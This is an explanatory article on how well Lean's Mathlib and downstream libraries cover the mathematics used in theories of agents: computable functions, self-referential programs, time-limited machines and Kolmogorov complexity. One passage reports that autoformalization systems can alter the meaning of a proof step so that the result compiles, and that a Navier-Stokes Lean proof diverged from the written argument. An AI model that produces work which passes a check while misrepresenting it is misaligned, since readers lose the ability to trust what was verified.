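# How far Lean's libraries cover the mathematics of agent theory, and whether gaps in them limit machine proof

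## Lean, Mathlib and the mathematical objects in theories of agents

Lean is a programming language and proof assistant. People and AI systems write definitions, statements and proofs in it, and a program checks the proofs. Leonardo de Moura introduced Lean in 2013 while at Microsoft, and *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) calls it the most popular proof assistant among mathematicians. Lean's main shared library of mathematics is Mathlib. Most large Lean projects and most provers (AI systems that write formal proofs) start from Mathlib's definitions and theorems.

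Researchers in agent foundations look for mathematical definitions and theorems about agents' beliefs, goals and decisions. An agent here is anything that receives observations and chooses actions. The field has many conjectures and few people, so it is an obvious place to try provers. But a prover can start on a conjecture only once people have written the conjecture, and the definitions it uses, in Lean.

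### A definition, a statement and a proof

Freer and Subramanian (2026), in *Lean*, a set of lecture notes, use an example that fits in three lines:

```
def odd (n : Nat) : Prop := ∃ k, n = 2 * k + 1
example : odd 3 :=
  ⟨1, by decide⟩
```

The top line defines `odd`. `Nat` is the type of natural numbers and `Prop` the type of statements, so `odd` turns a number n into the statement that n = 2k + 1 for some k. The middle line states that 3 is odd. Lean treats a statement as a type and a proof as an object of that type, so proving `odd 3` means constructing such an object. The last line does this by giving 1 as the required k and using a short command that has Lean confirm 3 = 2·1 + 1 by calculation. In the talk *Lean*, De Moura (2026) tries 2 in place of 1, and Lean rejects the proof because 2·2 + 1 is 5.

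Longer proofs use tactics, which are small programs that assemble the proof object step by step. An author who doesn't have a proof yet can write `sorry` instead, and the file still compiles, with a warning. People typically write an open conjecture in Lean as a statement followed by `sorry`.

### What the proof checker guarantees

One small program checks whether a finished proof object has the type that the statement requires. Lean users call it the kernel, but "proof checker" avoids confusion with kernels in probability theory. The reference version has about 8,000 lines of C++, by Freer and Subramanian's count. Tactics and AI provers sit outside the checker, so their errors can waste time but can't let a false theorem through, as long as the checker itself is correct. A separate command lists the axioms behind any theorem. A clean proof depends on at most three: equivalent propositions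 are equal, related elements become equal in the quotient, and an element can be chosen from any nonempty type. A `sorry` hidden deep in a proof also appears in this list.

Lean's checker has had bugs. In July 2026 it accepted an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture that exploited a missing check. The developers pushed a fix an hour after they received a minimal example (de Moura, 2026, *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*). Lean has since begun to ship with four additional checkers, so a false theorem would now have to get past several independent programs. One of them, con-leche, comes with a proof of its own consistency that assumes set theory is consistent (de Moura, 2026, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*).

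No checker can compare a formal statement with what its author meant. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that compiles but is false. It states that aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ for all natural numbers a, b, c and all n ≥ 3, but Lean's natural numbers include 0, so a = b = c = 0 refutes it. A mathematician who knows Lean spots this quickly. Other errors are harder to see, because Lean's libraries often give a function a default value where ordinary mathematics leaves it undefined. For instance, the integral of a non-integrable function is 0. A careless statement about an agent's expected reward would therefore count a divergent expectation as zero, and theorems proved from it would be formally correct but useless.

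Learning to read Lean statements need not take long. Taylor (2026) reports in *Lean for the working mathematician* that after about ten hours of classes, he could confidently check that AI had formalized his own papers correctly. However, he knew the mathematics well, and his field has settled definitions.

Checking a Lean proof also does not verify the informal proof it was translated from. Autoformalization is the machine translation of informal mathematics into Lean, and Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, show that a translating system can change the meaning of a step to make the result compile. They find that the Lean proof behind OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result does not correspond to the written one. The formal theorem still holds, but a researcher who wants to know whether the written argument works has to compare it with the Lean proof.

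### Mathlib and the libraries built on it

Mathlib began in 2017, when Mario Carneiro and Johannes Hölzl started a separate library from parts of Lean's core library. According to Rothgang's *Introduction to Mathlib* (2026), it held 285,000 theorems and 135,000 definitions from 770 contributors in August 2026, and software generated many of these entries. Freer and Subramanian had counted 266,437 theorems at the end of March, so the library gained more than 18,000 in about five months. Taylor says it covers most of undergraduate mathematics, a substantial part of graduate mathematics and some research topics.

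Mathlib now stands out because people have read it, rather than because of its size. Tau Ceti, an AI-generated library that builds on Mathlib, already has over 3 million lines, compared with Mathlib's 2.5 million. The Lean Community's *Mathlib's values* promises review by experts in the relevant mathematics and experts in Lean, so that users can trust definitions and statements to mean what a mathematician would expect. The maintainers, who numbered 28 in August, also commit to keeping accepted code working indefinitely.

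Mathlib's contributors state definitions as generally as they can, so a search for a textbook name can fail even when the library has the concept. For example, there is no separate definition of a vector space, because a vector space is a special case of a module. The library is also classical rather than constructive, and its contributors make almost no effort to keep definitions computable. A function in Mathlib need not be computable by any program, so a theorem about computable agents has to include computability as an explicit hypothesis.

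What belongs in Mathlib is also controversial, according to Rothgang, whose case studies include combinatorial game theory, Mathlib's own computability files and CSLib, a separate computer science library. (Combinatorial game theory studies games such as Nim and has little to do with the strategic games in which agents hold beliefs about each other.) So some of the mathematics required for theories of agents lies near the edge of what the maintainers consider their job.

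Work that falls outside Mathlib can go into a downstream library, a separate Lean project that imports Mathlib and adds to it. A downstream library can use any theorem in Mathlib, but Mathlib uses nothing from downstream libraries. One example is CSLib, which uses Mathlib's probability theory and notation for growth rates and adds models of computation, algorithms and logics. Barrett, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2026) say in *CSLib* that they may contribute general mathematics to Mathlib or keep it in CSLib, depending on the circumstances. In February 2026 they described the amount of computer science in Lean as still quite limited.

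Downstream projects do not have to use consistent definitions. LeanPool, a repository of significant projects from outside Mathlib, allows duplicate and even conflicting definitions.

### Three kinds of gap

A statement and its proof rely on definitions, lemmas, and theorems that link one definition to another. The library may lack any of these, and it matters which kind is missing.

Nobody can state a conjecture in Lean until someone has defined the notions it mentions. In November 2026, Mathlib lacked the cycle class map and other notions needed to state the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in algebraic geometry. The Xena post reports that a proposed Lean statement of the conjecture therefore rested on more than 10,000 lines of new code. Someone also has to check such definitions carefully. The company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups whose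 statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in Tau Ceti, but the post's author had not yet met anyone who claimed to have checked the definitions of the sporadic groups with care.

It is unclear how many such definitions mathematics as a whole still needs. De Moura estimated in his talk that modern research mathematics needs fewer than 1,000 more. The month before, in the forum thread *O(1000) definitions for Annals*, Commelin (2026) had questioned a figure of that size and guessed at least ten times as many. Mathlib then held 124,201 definitions, so a shortfall of 1,000 would make it 99% complete, whereas his own impression was 10% or less. De Moura's figure is compatible with that impression only if one definition in a research paper requires roughly a thousand in Lean. This is discouraging for a new field, because a concept that takes a paragraph on paper may need a small library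 of supporting definitions in Lean.

When a lemma is missing, the conjecture can still be stated in Lean, but its proof must build more than the library supplies. The statement of Fermat's Last Theorem needs only whole numbers and powers. Rothgang still listed its formalization as in progress in August 2026. On September 4, Anthropic announced a complete formalization of 13 million lines of Lean, which AI had generated in 11 days. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, whose statement was already in Mathlib, followed in November. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, describes Levent Alpöge's proof as a library of 17 million lines whose only direct dependency is Mathlib.

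Line counts like these overstate the gap because they include both the argument and the background it needed. De Finetti's theorem, a result about random sequences whose order does not matter, gives a better measure of the gap. Its formalization took over 43,000 lines, and Freer and Subramanian say that most of the effort went into measure theory that Mathlib lacked. They also warn that a missing dependency can take more work than the theorem that needs it, and can have missing dependencies of its own.

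When a link is missing, two definitions of the same concept exist but no theorem connects them. Suppose one library defines an odd number as 2k + 1, as above, and another defines it as a number that leaves remainder 1 on division by 2. Lean does not treat the two as interchangeable, so no theorem about one applies to the other until someone proves them equivalent. That proof is short. For two definitions of a computable function, or of a probability distribution over infinite sequences, the equivalence may be a substantial theorem, and trying to prove it may reveal that the definitions disagree.

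The three gaps also differ in how much human attention they need. A prover can fill in a missing lemma unsupervised, since the checker verifies the proof. It can also write a missing definition, but a person still has to read it, because a wrong definition can compile. A prover can do most of the work of supplying a missing link, and a proof that two independently written definitions are equivalent also makes both more credible.

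### What theories of agents use

Theories of agents draw on several parts of mathematics that developed separately. The table lists the main objects, with one standard result for each.

| Object | Use in a theory of agents | Well-known result |
|---|---|---|
| Programs that read their own source | Agents that reason about themselves or about copies of themselves | Kleene's recursion theorem |
| Simplicity priors | Beliefs that give more weight to shorter explanations | Solomonoff's convergence theorem |
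| Provability predicates | Agents that act on what they can prove | Löb's theorem |
| Histories with probabilities | Long runs of actions and observations | Ionescu-Tulcea theorem |
| Policies and values | Rules for acting, and the reward each can expect | Bellman's optimality equation |
| Equilibria | Several agents, each responding to the others | Nash's existence theorem |

All six results are decades old and have textbook proofs, so adding any that Lean's libraries lack would take formalization work but no new mathematics. Conjectures in agent foundations usually need definitions from more than one row of the table. Defining an agent that maximizes expected reward under a simplicity prior over possible environments already requires simplicity priors, histories, and policies with their values. If those definitions are in separate libraries, even stating a conjecture about such an agent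 may first require connecting the libraries.

The library, the prover or something else could limit machine proof of new results about these objects. Freer and Subramanian wrote in March 2026 that missing dependencies are often the binding constraint on formalization. The proofs of Fermat's Last Theorem and the Riemann hypothesis are evidence against that view as it applies to missing lemmas, because each project produced the lemmas it needed, millions of lines of them. They are weaker evidence about agents, because number theorists settled how to state the Riemann hypothesis long before Lean existed, while researchers in agent foundations are still looking for many of their definitions. De Moura expects AI to write the proofs and even draft the specifications, leaving people to read each formal statement and confirm that it means what they intended.

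These answers lead to different predictions. If the library is the constraint, provers should fail where background material is missing and succeed soon after someone adds it. If the prover is the constraint, conjectures should stay open even where the library has every definition and lemma they need. Public records such as lean-eval, a benchmark of hard theorems, can help distinguish these two cases, but every problem in it is already stated. If agreed and correct statements are what is scarce, proofs should come quickly once a statement exists, and most of the field's open problems should lack one.

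## Computable functions and Turing machines

An agent that reasons about its own or another agent's source code has to be a program, so theorems about it have to treat programs as mathematical objects. Mathlib has supported this since 2018. *Formalizing computability theory via partial recursive functions* (Carneiro, 2018) describes the design, which took about 3,300 lines of Lean.

### Partial recursive functions

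Textbooks usually define "computable" with Turing machines, but building programs out of tape movements is laborious. Carneiro started from functions on natural numbers instead. The primitive recursive functions are those one can build from zero, the successor function and projections, by composition and by recursion of the form

h(a, 0) = f(a), h(a, m + 1) = g(a, m, h(a, m)).

Primitive recursion works like a loop whose number of iterations is fixed before it starts, so every primitive recursive function halts. Adding unbounded search, which tries 0, 1, 2 and so on until a test succeeds, gives the partial recursive functions. The search may never succeed, so a partial recursive function can be undefined on some inputs.

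Undefined values are awkward in Lean, where every computation terminates. Carneiro's solution is a type `Part α` of possibly undefined values. Each element consists of a proposition, which is true if the value exists, and a function that returns the value when given a proof of that proposition. For a program that runs forever, the proposition is false. Unlike Mathlib's integral, `Part α` does not replace undefined values with a default, so one can state directly that an agent never produces an action. In Mathlib, `Partrec f` means that f is partial recursive, and `Computable f` means that f is also defined everywhere.

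Agents receive observations and histories rather than numbers, so these types need a numbering before `Computable` can apply to them. The choice of numbering matters because the halting problem would become trivial if someone gave even numbers to the programs that halt and odd numbers to the rest. Lean therefore fixes one numbering for each basic type and derives the numberings of pairs, lists and optional values automatically. For example, the optional pair `some (2,3)` has number 12, because the pairing function sends (2, 3) to 3² + 2 = 11 and `some` adds 1. Mathlib also requires that decoding a number and encoding the result again be primitive recursive, which prevents a numbering from adding computational power.

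Only countable types can have a numbering. Finite histories over a countable set of observations have one, but infinite histories and real numbers do not. `Computable` therefore doesn't apply to a function that returns an agent's real-valued probability for an event. Such functions need a separate definition of computability, for instance one based on rational approximations.

### Program codes

Mathlib represents programs with a type `Code`, so that one program can take another as input. The type has one constructor for each way of building a partial recursive function. A program takes a single number, which can encode a pair.

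| Constructor | Result on input n |
|---|---|
| `zero` | 0 |
| `succ` | n + 1 |
| `left`, `right` | the first or second member of the pair that n stands for |
| `pair f g` | the number of the pair (f(n), g(n)) |
| `comp f g` | f(g(n)) |
| `prec f g` | for n = (a, m), the value h(a, m) of the recursion above |
| `rfind' f` | for n = (a, m), the least k ≥ m with f(a, k) = 0 |

An evaluator, `eval`, runs a code on a number. Mathlib's *Gödel Numbering for Partial Recursive Functions* includes a proof that a function is partial recursive exactly when some code computes it. Codes are numbered too, so `eval` can itself be treated as a function on numbers. To prove that it is partial recursive, Carneiro defined a second evaluator, `evaln`, which takes a bound k and returns no value if the computation exceeds it. `evaln` always halts and is primitive recursive. Running it with k = 0, 1, 2 and so on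 until it returns a value reproduces `eval`, so `eval` is partial recursive and some code can interpret all codes.

The standard impossibility results follow from this. Mathlib's *Computability theory and the halting problem* proves that no program can decide which codes halt on a given fixed input, although a program can list those that do. It also proves Rice's theorem, that no program can decide a property of codes that depends only on the function they compute, unless all codes have the property or none do. For example, no agent can tell from an arbitrary opponent's source code whether the opponent will cooperate on every input.

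### A program that uses its own source code

Informally, Kleene's recursion theorem states that a program can have access to its own code (Keller 2010, *The Recursion Theorem*). Mathlib's version, `fixed_point₂`, states that for any partial recursive function f of a code and a number, there is a code c such that running c on every n gives f(c, n). To write a program that uses its own source, one can therefore define f with the source as an extra input, and the theorem gives a program c that computes f with c's own code as that input.

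Suppose two programs play a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. Each receives the other's source code as a number and outputs 1 to cooperate or 0 to defect. We want a program that cooperates with exact copies of itself and defects against everything else. In Lean, with Mathlib's `Code` in scope, the claim that one exists is:

```
∃ c : Code, ∀ n : ℕ,
  c.eval n = Part.some (if n = Encodable.encode c then 1 else 0)
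```

Let f(c, n) be 1 if n is the number of c, and 0 otherwise. Finding the number of a code and comparing two numbers are both computable, so f is partial recursive and the theorem gives the required c. Two copies of c cooperate with each other, and c cooperates with no other program.

The proof of the recursion theorem shows where the self-reference comes from. It uses a function `curry` that takes a program p and a number a and returns a program that, given n, runs p on the pair (a, n). The main step is Rogers's fixed-point theorem: for any computable map T from programs to programs, there is a program c such that c and T(c) compute the same function.

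1. Let g be a program that, on input (x, n), runs program x on its own number, reads the output as a program, and runs that program on n.
2. Let F be a program that, on input x, outputs T(`curry` g x).
3. Set c = `curry` g F. On input n, c runs g on (F, n). This runs F on its own number, which gives T(`curry` g F) = T(c), and then runs T(c) on n. So c and T(c) agree on every n.

Kleene's version follows from applying Rogers's theorem to the map that sends c to `curry` p c, where p is a program for f. The theorem gives a program c that behaves like `curry` p c, which computes f(c, n) on input n.

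The cooperating program defects against an opponent whose code differs from its own by one harmless edit. It can't instead test whether the opponent computes the same function, because Rice's theorem shows that no algorithm can decide this for every opponent. Simulating the opponent doesn't reliably help either, since two programs that each begin by running the other will never finish. Programs that search for proofs about each other can do better, but they also need a formal notion of provability.

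Proofs about agents that write other programs can also be inconvenient, because some of Mathlib's proofs construct a program without making it available for reuse, as Park (2026) found in *Oracle Computability Theory*. For instance, Mathlib proves that folding a primitive recursive function over a list is primitive recursive, but the program that performs the fold appears only inside the proof. Anyone who wants to show that a program can turn code for the function into code for the fold has to repeat the construction. Park's own library builds explicit codes from the start. Carneiro replied that Mathlib already does this for most functions on codes, and that the early examples don't because the library defines `Code` only near the end.

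### Turing machines and the missing converse

Mathlib also has three models of Turing machines, named TM0, TM1 and TM2 in its *Turing machines*. TM0 is the most basic tape machine, and TM1 adds a more convenient programming language. TM2 replaces the tape with a finite collection of stacks, and its programs push and pop symbols. A TM1 machine can emulate a TM2 machine by laying the stacks side by side on one tape. For each stack operation, it must move to the end of a stack and back, so emulating k TM2 steps on an input of length m takes on the order of (m + k)k steps.

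Mathlib translates partial recursive functions into TM2 machines. As its *Modelling partial recursive functions using Turing machines* explains, the translation first rewrites the function in a small language whose programs act on lists of numbers. It then turns the program into a sequence of small steps, with an explicit record of the work still to do. Finally, it builds a machine with four stacks, one of which holds the data for that pending work. The main theorem is that the machine halts with a given result exactly when the original program has that result.

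This shows that Turing machines can compute every partial recursive function. Carneiro (2020), in *Turing machines*, announced the translation and left the converse for later, though he expected it to be much easier. It was still missing in 2026, when Morrison, in *General recursive equals Turing computable*, posed the equivalence for total functions as a benchmark problem:

```
Computable f ↔ Nonempty (TM2Computable encodeNat encodeNat f)
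```

Here `encodeNat` writes a number in binary. Mathlib already had predicates for both sides, but no theorem linked them. In Morrison's short outline of the missing half, one step of a machine is a primitive recursive operation on its state and stacks, so a partial recursive function can run the machine until it halts and decode the output.

The missing half, the conversion of Turing machines to recursive functions, matters most for impossibility results. To show that no Turing machine can do something, one supposes that a machine does it, converts the machine to a recursive function and derives a contradiction. To show that a Turing machine can do something, it is enough to find a recursive function that does it and apply the existing translation. Three AI provers proved the equivalence in June and July 2026, but there is no sign that Mathlib's maintainers have merged any of the proofs.

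Langlib, a library downstream of Mathlib, has a closely related theorem, *Turing machines recognize exactly the recursively enumerable languages (TM = RE)*, which defines these languages as the ones that unrestricted grammars generate. To get from a grammar to a machine, Langlib searches through derivations with a computable test and compiles the search using Mathlib's translation. For the converse, it builds a grammar whose rules mimic the machine's transitions. This theorem covers machines that accept or reject words, whereas Morrison's is about machines that output numbers, so it helps with the missing link but doesn't supply it.

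### Oracles and Turing degrees

Some theories assume that agents have abilities no program has, such as deciding whether any given program halts. Computability theory models such abilities with an oracle, a function whose values a program can look up without computing them. A function f is Turing reducible to g if some program with g as its oracle computes f. Two functions have the same Turing degree if each is reducible to the other.

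Mathlib's definition adds the oracle functions to the basic functions from which one builds partial recursive functions. Duve and Roth, in *Foundations of Algorithmic Randomness and Computability*, explain the Lean definitions and extend them. They show that any two degrees have a least upper bound. They also assign numbers to oracle programs and define the jump of a function, the halting problem for programs with that function as an oracle.

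In February 2026 Park objected that Mathlib's definition of a Turing degree was incorrect. Mathlib allows partial functions as oracles, so a program never halts if it queries an oracle on an input where the oracle is undefined. The usual definition allows only total functions.

Allowing partial functions as oracles creates degrees that don't exist in the usual theory, where every Turing degree is a class of total functions. For example, let h be the function that returns 0 for every program that runs forever on input 0 and is undefined for every program that halts on that input. Then h is not partial recursive, because otherwise one could list the programs that run forever and so solve the halting problem. But h is almost useless as an oracle, because 0 is the only value it returns. If a program with oracle h computes a total function, replacing h with the constant function 0 changes no result,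 so the total function is computable without an oracle. The degree of h is therefore above that of the computable functions but contains no total function.

Tanner Duve agreed with the objection but considered it a matter of naming, since Mathlib's relation generalizes the usual one. He suggested renaming it `PartialReducible` and defining Turing reducibility as its restriction to total functions. Carneiro preferred to leave the definitions alone because anyone who needs the special case can restrict to it, which is also why Mathlib has modules rather than vector spaces. Park accepted this, and there is no sign of a renaming since. Under these definitions, a theorem about all of Mathlib's `TuringDegree` also covers unusual degrees like that of h, so a researcher who means only the usual degrees has to add totality as a hypothesis.

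The dispute arose because Park wanted to contribute a formalization of the Kleene–Post theorem, which is that there are two degrees, neither reducible to the other. Duve thought the formalization belonged in Mathlib but expected that reviewers would be hard to find.

### Running time

Real agents have limited time, which everything so far ignores. The bounded evaluator `evaln` takes a bound k, but k limits the size of the numbers that occur, including the input, rather than the running time. A number with d binary digits can be almost 2ᵈ, so k may have to be exponential in the length of the input even for a program that does nothing.

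The numbering of lists is also unsuitable. Carneiro estimated in 2020 that the number assigned to a list grows roughly doubly exponentially with the list's length. The number assigned to a history would then have exponentially many digits, so an agent that ran in time polynomial in the number of digits could take time exponential in the length of the history.

Mathlib's *Computable functions* describes `FinTM2`, a version of TM2 used for measuring running time. It requires finitely many stacks, program labels and internal states. With infinitely many internal states, a machine could produce the values of a noncomputable function in a single step. For a function f, the structure `TM2ComputableInPolyTime` consists of such a machine, a polynomial p, and a proof that the machine outputs f(x) within p(n) steps, where n is the length of the input. One step may include several stack operations,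 but this changes the count by at most a constant factor for each machine.

These definitions are enough to state that an agent's policy runs in polynomial time, but Mathlib offers little help in proving it. The file proves only that the identity function runs in polynomial time. According to a comment in the file, Mathlib's translation of recursive functions into machines is also polynomial-time, but the file does not prove this. BoltonBailey (2025), in *feat(Computability): Single-tape TM complexity*, points out that even running one `FinTM2` machine after another is complicated, because one has to merge their programs and translate every statement. He proposed a simpler single-tape model with a theorem about composition, but it was still open in April 2026.

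Results about time are also hard to state correctly. In *Formalise the proposition P ≠NP*, the forum user Mr Proof (2024) asked whether anyone had stated this conjecture in Lean, and other users replied that Mathlib essentially had P but not NP. P contains the yes-or-no problems that a machine can solve in polynomial time, and NP those whose solutions a machine can check in polynomial time. The users then drafted a definition of NP. One draft measured time against the combined length of the input and the proposed solution, which is wrong because a very long solution would give the machine extra time. The corrected draft stated P ≠ NP for every type of input, which is false for finite types because a machine can store all the answers in a table. A conjecture about polynomial-time agents can fail in the same way. If an agent acts for at most ten rounds and has finitely many possible observations,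 all its deterministic policies are finite tables, so the time limit excludes none of them.

### Complexitylib and CSLib

Complexitylib, a downstream library whose contributors use AI assistants, supplies much of what Mathlib lacks. It starts from multi-tape Turing machines and uses no `sorry` and no extra axioms. By October 2026 it included the Cook–Levin theorem that SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false satisfies a logical formula, is NP-complete. This means that every problem in NP reduces to SAT in polynomial time. It also has the PCP theorem and many results about space, randomness and circuits.

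A few of its theorems are directly useful for agents. By Cobham's theorem, a function is computable in polynomial time exactly when it can be built from certain basic functions by composition and a restricted form of recursion, so one can prove that a policy runs in polynomial time without designing a machine for it. Another theorem gives a universal machine that simulates any other with polynomial overhead, which an agent needs to predict another agent with limited computation. The time hierarchy theorem shows that, for suitable time bounds, machines with sufficiently more time can solve strictly more problems.

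CSLib is developing its own machine models. In March 2026, crei (2026) submitted multi-tape machines in *Multi-tape Turing machine* to supplement the library's single-tape ones. crei (2026) also worked on a common interface for machine models, so that users could add oracles to any model without rewriting it. In June, fmontesi (2026) proposed nondeterministic machines based on the library's theory of transition systems.

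CSLib also has a lighter tool, described by Barrett and colleagues, a type `TimeM` whose elements pair a value with an operation count. Whoever writes an algorithm marks the operations to be counted, and Lean adds up the marks. Barrett and colleagues use it to show that merge sort on n items needs at most n⌈log₂ n⌉ comparisons. `TimeM` is suitable for analysing a particular algorithm, but it can't express a limit on what all agents can do. A function with no marked operations has a count of 0 even if no program computes it, so "every agent with an operation count of at most k" would include agents that solve the halting problem.

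### Choosing a model for a time-limited agent

For an agent with no time limit, Mathlib's `Code` is the best choice because it comes with the recursion theorem and Rice's theorem. For an agent with a time limit, Complexitylib's multi-tape machines are the best choice for new statements because many theorems about them have already been proved. Complexitylib also includes a proof that its machines and CSLib's multi-tape machines simulate each other with only constant-factor overhead in time. The two libraries therefore have the same class P, and results about polynomial-time agents carry over between them. Results about space carry over only from Complexitylib to CSLib, which is another reason to start with Complexitylib.

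The main drawback is losing the theorems about `Code`. Complexitylib's list of main results includes no link to Mathlib's codes or to `FinTM2`. Comparing two source codes is fast, so a polynomial-time version of the program that cooperates only with its copies should exist. But Mathlib's recursion theorem provides a `Code` with no bound on its running time, so someone would have to prove a version of the theorem for multi-tape machines that tracks running time. The universal machine should make this easier.

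The statement must also specify how observations and actions are encoded as strings, since Mathlib's automatic numbering of lists is unsuitable. The time limit should be polynomial, or at least allow for a constant factor, because the same agent could meet a limit of exactly n² steps in one model of computation and exceed it in another.

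## Kolmogorov complexity and Solomonoff induction

Many theories of agents assume that simpler explanations are more likely, and they usually measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a given string. Between February and November 2026, Lean's coverage of this subject grew from the basic definitions to most of a 14-chapter textbook.

### Plain complexity

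A decompressor is a partial recursive function D from binary strings to binary strings. If D(p) = x, then p is a description of x. The plain complexity of x with respect to D, written C_D(x), is the length of its shortest description. With Mathlib's partial functions, one can write this as:

```
noncomputable def complexity (D : List Bool →. List Bool) (x : List Bool) : ℕ∞ :=
  ⨅ (p : List Bool) (_ : x ∈ D p), (p.length : ℕ∞)
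```

Here `→.` marks a function that may be undefined, `x ∈ D p` means D halts on p with output x, and `⨅` takes the smallest length. `ℕ∞` is the natural numbers with infinity added, so a string with no description has infinite complexity.

The invariance theorem states that there is an optimal decompressor U, meaning that for every decompressor D there is a constant c with C_U(x) ≤ C_D(x) + c for all x. The choice between optimal decompressors therefore changes the complexity of a string by at most an additive constant that does not depend on the string.

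The proof constructs a header for each decompressor by doubling every bit of a program for it and adding 01 at the end, so that U can recognize where the header ends. When U receives a header followed by p, it runs the corresponding decompressor on p. If p is the shortest description of x for D, then D's header followed by p is a description of x for U. So c can be the length of D's header.

For example, a 5-bit program gets a header of 2·5 + 2 = 12 bits. If D describes a string in 300 bits, U can describe it in at most 312, and possibly fewer, because another decompressor may give a shorter description. If two optimal machines can simulate each other with 12-bit headers, the complexities they assign to any string differ by at most 12 bits.

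In Lean, the theorem has to assume that D is partial recursive, because the definition above accepts any partial function and the theorem is false without this assumption. Given any U, we can define a D that, for each n, maps the input of n zeros to a string whose complexity under U is at least 2n. That string's complexity under D is at most n, so the two complexities differ by at least n, and no constant bounds the difference for every n.

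A constant of 12 bits can still matter to an agent. If the agent gives each hypothesis a weight of 2 to the power of minus its complexity, changing the machine can change a weight by a factor of 2¹² = 4,096.

Some theorems also depend on the choice of optimal machine. Milovanov (2026), in *Limit on the computational power of C-random strings*, builds an optimal machine that runs a standard machine on p when its input is d zeros followed by p, so each program for the standard machine becomes d bits longer. When the input starts with 1, it runs a function designed for the proof. A string is random for a machine if its complexity on that machine is at least its length. No polynomial-time program can solve the halting problem by checking which strings are random for Milovanov's machine. Earlier work had shown that some polynomial-time program can do so for a different optimal machine. A conjecture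 about agents with simplicity priors should therefore specify whether it is about every optimal machine or only some.

### Counting and uncomputability

Most strings have no short description. Only 2⁰ + 2¹ + … + 2⁹ = 1,023 programs are shorter than 10 bits, and each describes at most one string. There are 1,048,576 strings of 20 bits, so fewer than one in a thousand of them have complexity below 10. The same counting argument shows that every length has at least one incompressible string.

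No program can compute the complexity of every string. If one could, another program could take a number N, search for the first string with complexity above N, and print it. That program and N together take about log₂ N bits plus a constant, which is less than N for large N. The string would then have a description shorter than its complexity, which the definition of complexity rules out.

The proof of Chaitin's incompleteness theorem uses a similar search, but through the proofs of a formal system. If the system proves only true statements about complexity, there is a constant N such that it can't prove that any specific string has complexity above N, even though almost all long strings do. An agent that relies on proofs can discover that a shorter explanation of its observations exists, but if its current explanation is beyond a certain length, it can therefore never prove that this explanation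 is the shortest.

### Prefix complexity

Plain complexity C(x) doesn't give usable prior weights, because the weights 2^(−C(x)) sum to infinity over all strings. Every string of length n has complexity at most n + c for a fixed constant c, so the 2ⁿ strings of each length n have a total weight of at least 2ⁿ · 2⁻ⁿ⁻ᶜ = 2⁻ᶜ.

Prefix complexity, written K, solves this by allowing only machines on which no valid program is the beginning of another. If such a machine reads fair coin flips, a program of length ℓ comes up with probability 2^(−ℓ), and two valid programs can't both come up at the start of the same sequence of flips. The probabilities of all valid programs therefore add up to at most 1, which is Kraft's inequality. The weights 2^(−K(x)) therefore also add up to at most 1. Programs are slightly longer on these machines because each has to indicate where it ends. K(x) is at most the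 length of x plus about twice the logarithm of that length.

### Milovanov's library

In a forum exchange (Kjos-Hanssen and Cilibrasi, 2021), Kjos-Hanssen thought nobody had yet formalized Kolmogorov complexity in Lean. On February 23, 2026, Milovanov announced a library for it in *Foundations of Kolmogorov complexity* (2026). He built it on Mathlib's partial recursive functions, so he didn't need his own model of computation. The library included a universal decompressor, the invariance theorem, the existence of incompressible strings and the uncomputability of complexity. It also included two basic inequalities: a string's complexity is at most its length plus a constant, and applying a computable function raises complexity by at most a constant.

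By late June the library also had prefix machines, Kraft's inequality and its converse, and Chaitin-style incompleteness. Its documentation at the time, *Formalization of Algorithmic Information Theory in Lean 4* on Reservoir, Lean's package index, included a warning that the prefix material was still under development. In particular, the library had no finished version of the coding theorem, which links two measures of simplicity. The theorem states that K(x) equals, up to a constant, minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability that a universal prefix machine outputs x when it reads coin flips.

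According to its current documentation, Reservoir's *Formalized Algorithmic Information Theory in Lean 4*, the library now covers nearly all the numbered theorems and most of the problems in the standard textbook, *Kolmogorov Complexity and Algorithmic Randomness* by Shen, Uspensky and Vereshchagin (2017). A separate table matches each item in the book to its Lean counterpart. The latest release, on November 29, works with Lean 4.36, and one other package in the index depends on the library (Reservoir's *kolmogorov_complexity* (2026)).

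The library also contains Milovanov's theorem about random strings and results from several other research papers. Formalizing them exposed problems in the published proofs. The library includes a counterexample to a lemma in a 2024 paper by Milovanov, and it changes a construction from another proof that seems to have a gap.

The incompleteness theorems apply to any formal system that meets certain abstract conditions. To apply them to a particular theory of arithmetic, someone has to prove in Lean that the theory meets these conditions.

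It is unclear how much of the library AI wrote. Neither the February announcement nor the documentation from June and November mentions AI. The library grew from basic inequalities to 14 chapters in nine months, which suggests heavy use of AI, but this is only an inference from the pace. An audit script searches the code for `sorry` and checks which axioms the theorems use, so hidden gaps in the proofs are unlikely, whoever wrote them.

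### Random infinite sequences

The library also covers Martin-Löf randomness, which extends the idea of a random string to infinite sequences. An infinite binary sequence is random in this sense if there is a constant c such that, for every n, its first n bits have prefix complexity at least n − c.

Another definition uses betting. A sequence is Kolmogorov–Loveland random, or KL-random, if no computable strategy can win unlimited money by betting on its bits, even if it chooses the order in which it sees them. Every Martin-Löf random sequence is KL-random, but for decades nobody knew whether the converse holds. Liu and Meng have now proved that it doesn't, and a Lean formalization confirms their theorem.

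*Base dependence and lowness for Kolmogorov-Loveland randomness* (Kjos-Hanssen, 2026) uses their construction to find a real number that is KL-random in base 4 but not in base 2. Each base-4 digit stands for two bits, so a base-4 strategy must read both bits together. A base-2 strategy can read many other bits after the first and before the second, which gives it more ways to win.

Kjos-Hanssen's paper is dated November 27, 2026, and Lean proofs already exist for two of its three main results and part of the third. Missing background material is not stopping new research in this area from being formalized in Lean. However, this formalization is separate from Milovanov's library, so anyone who wants to combine their theorems must first show that the definitions agree.

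### Solomonoff's prior

Solomonoff induction is an idealized method for predicting a sequence. It weights hypotheses by their simplicity and updates the weights by Bayes' rule, as *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity* explains.

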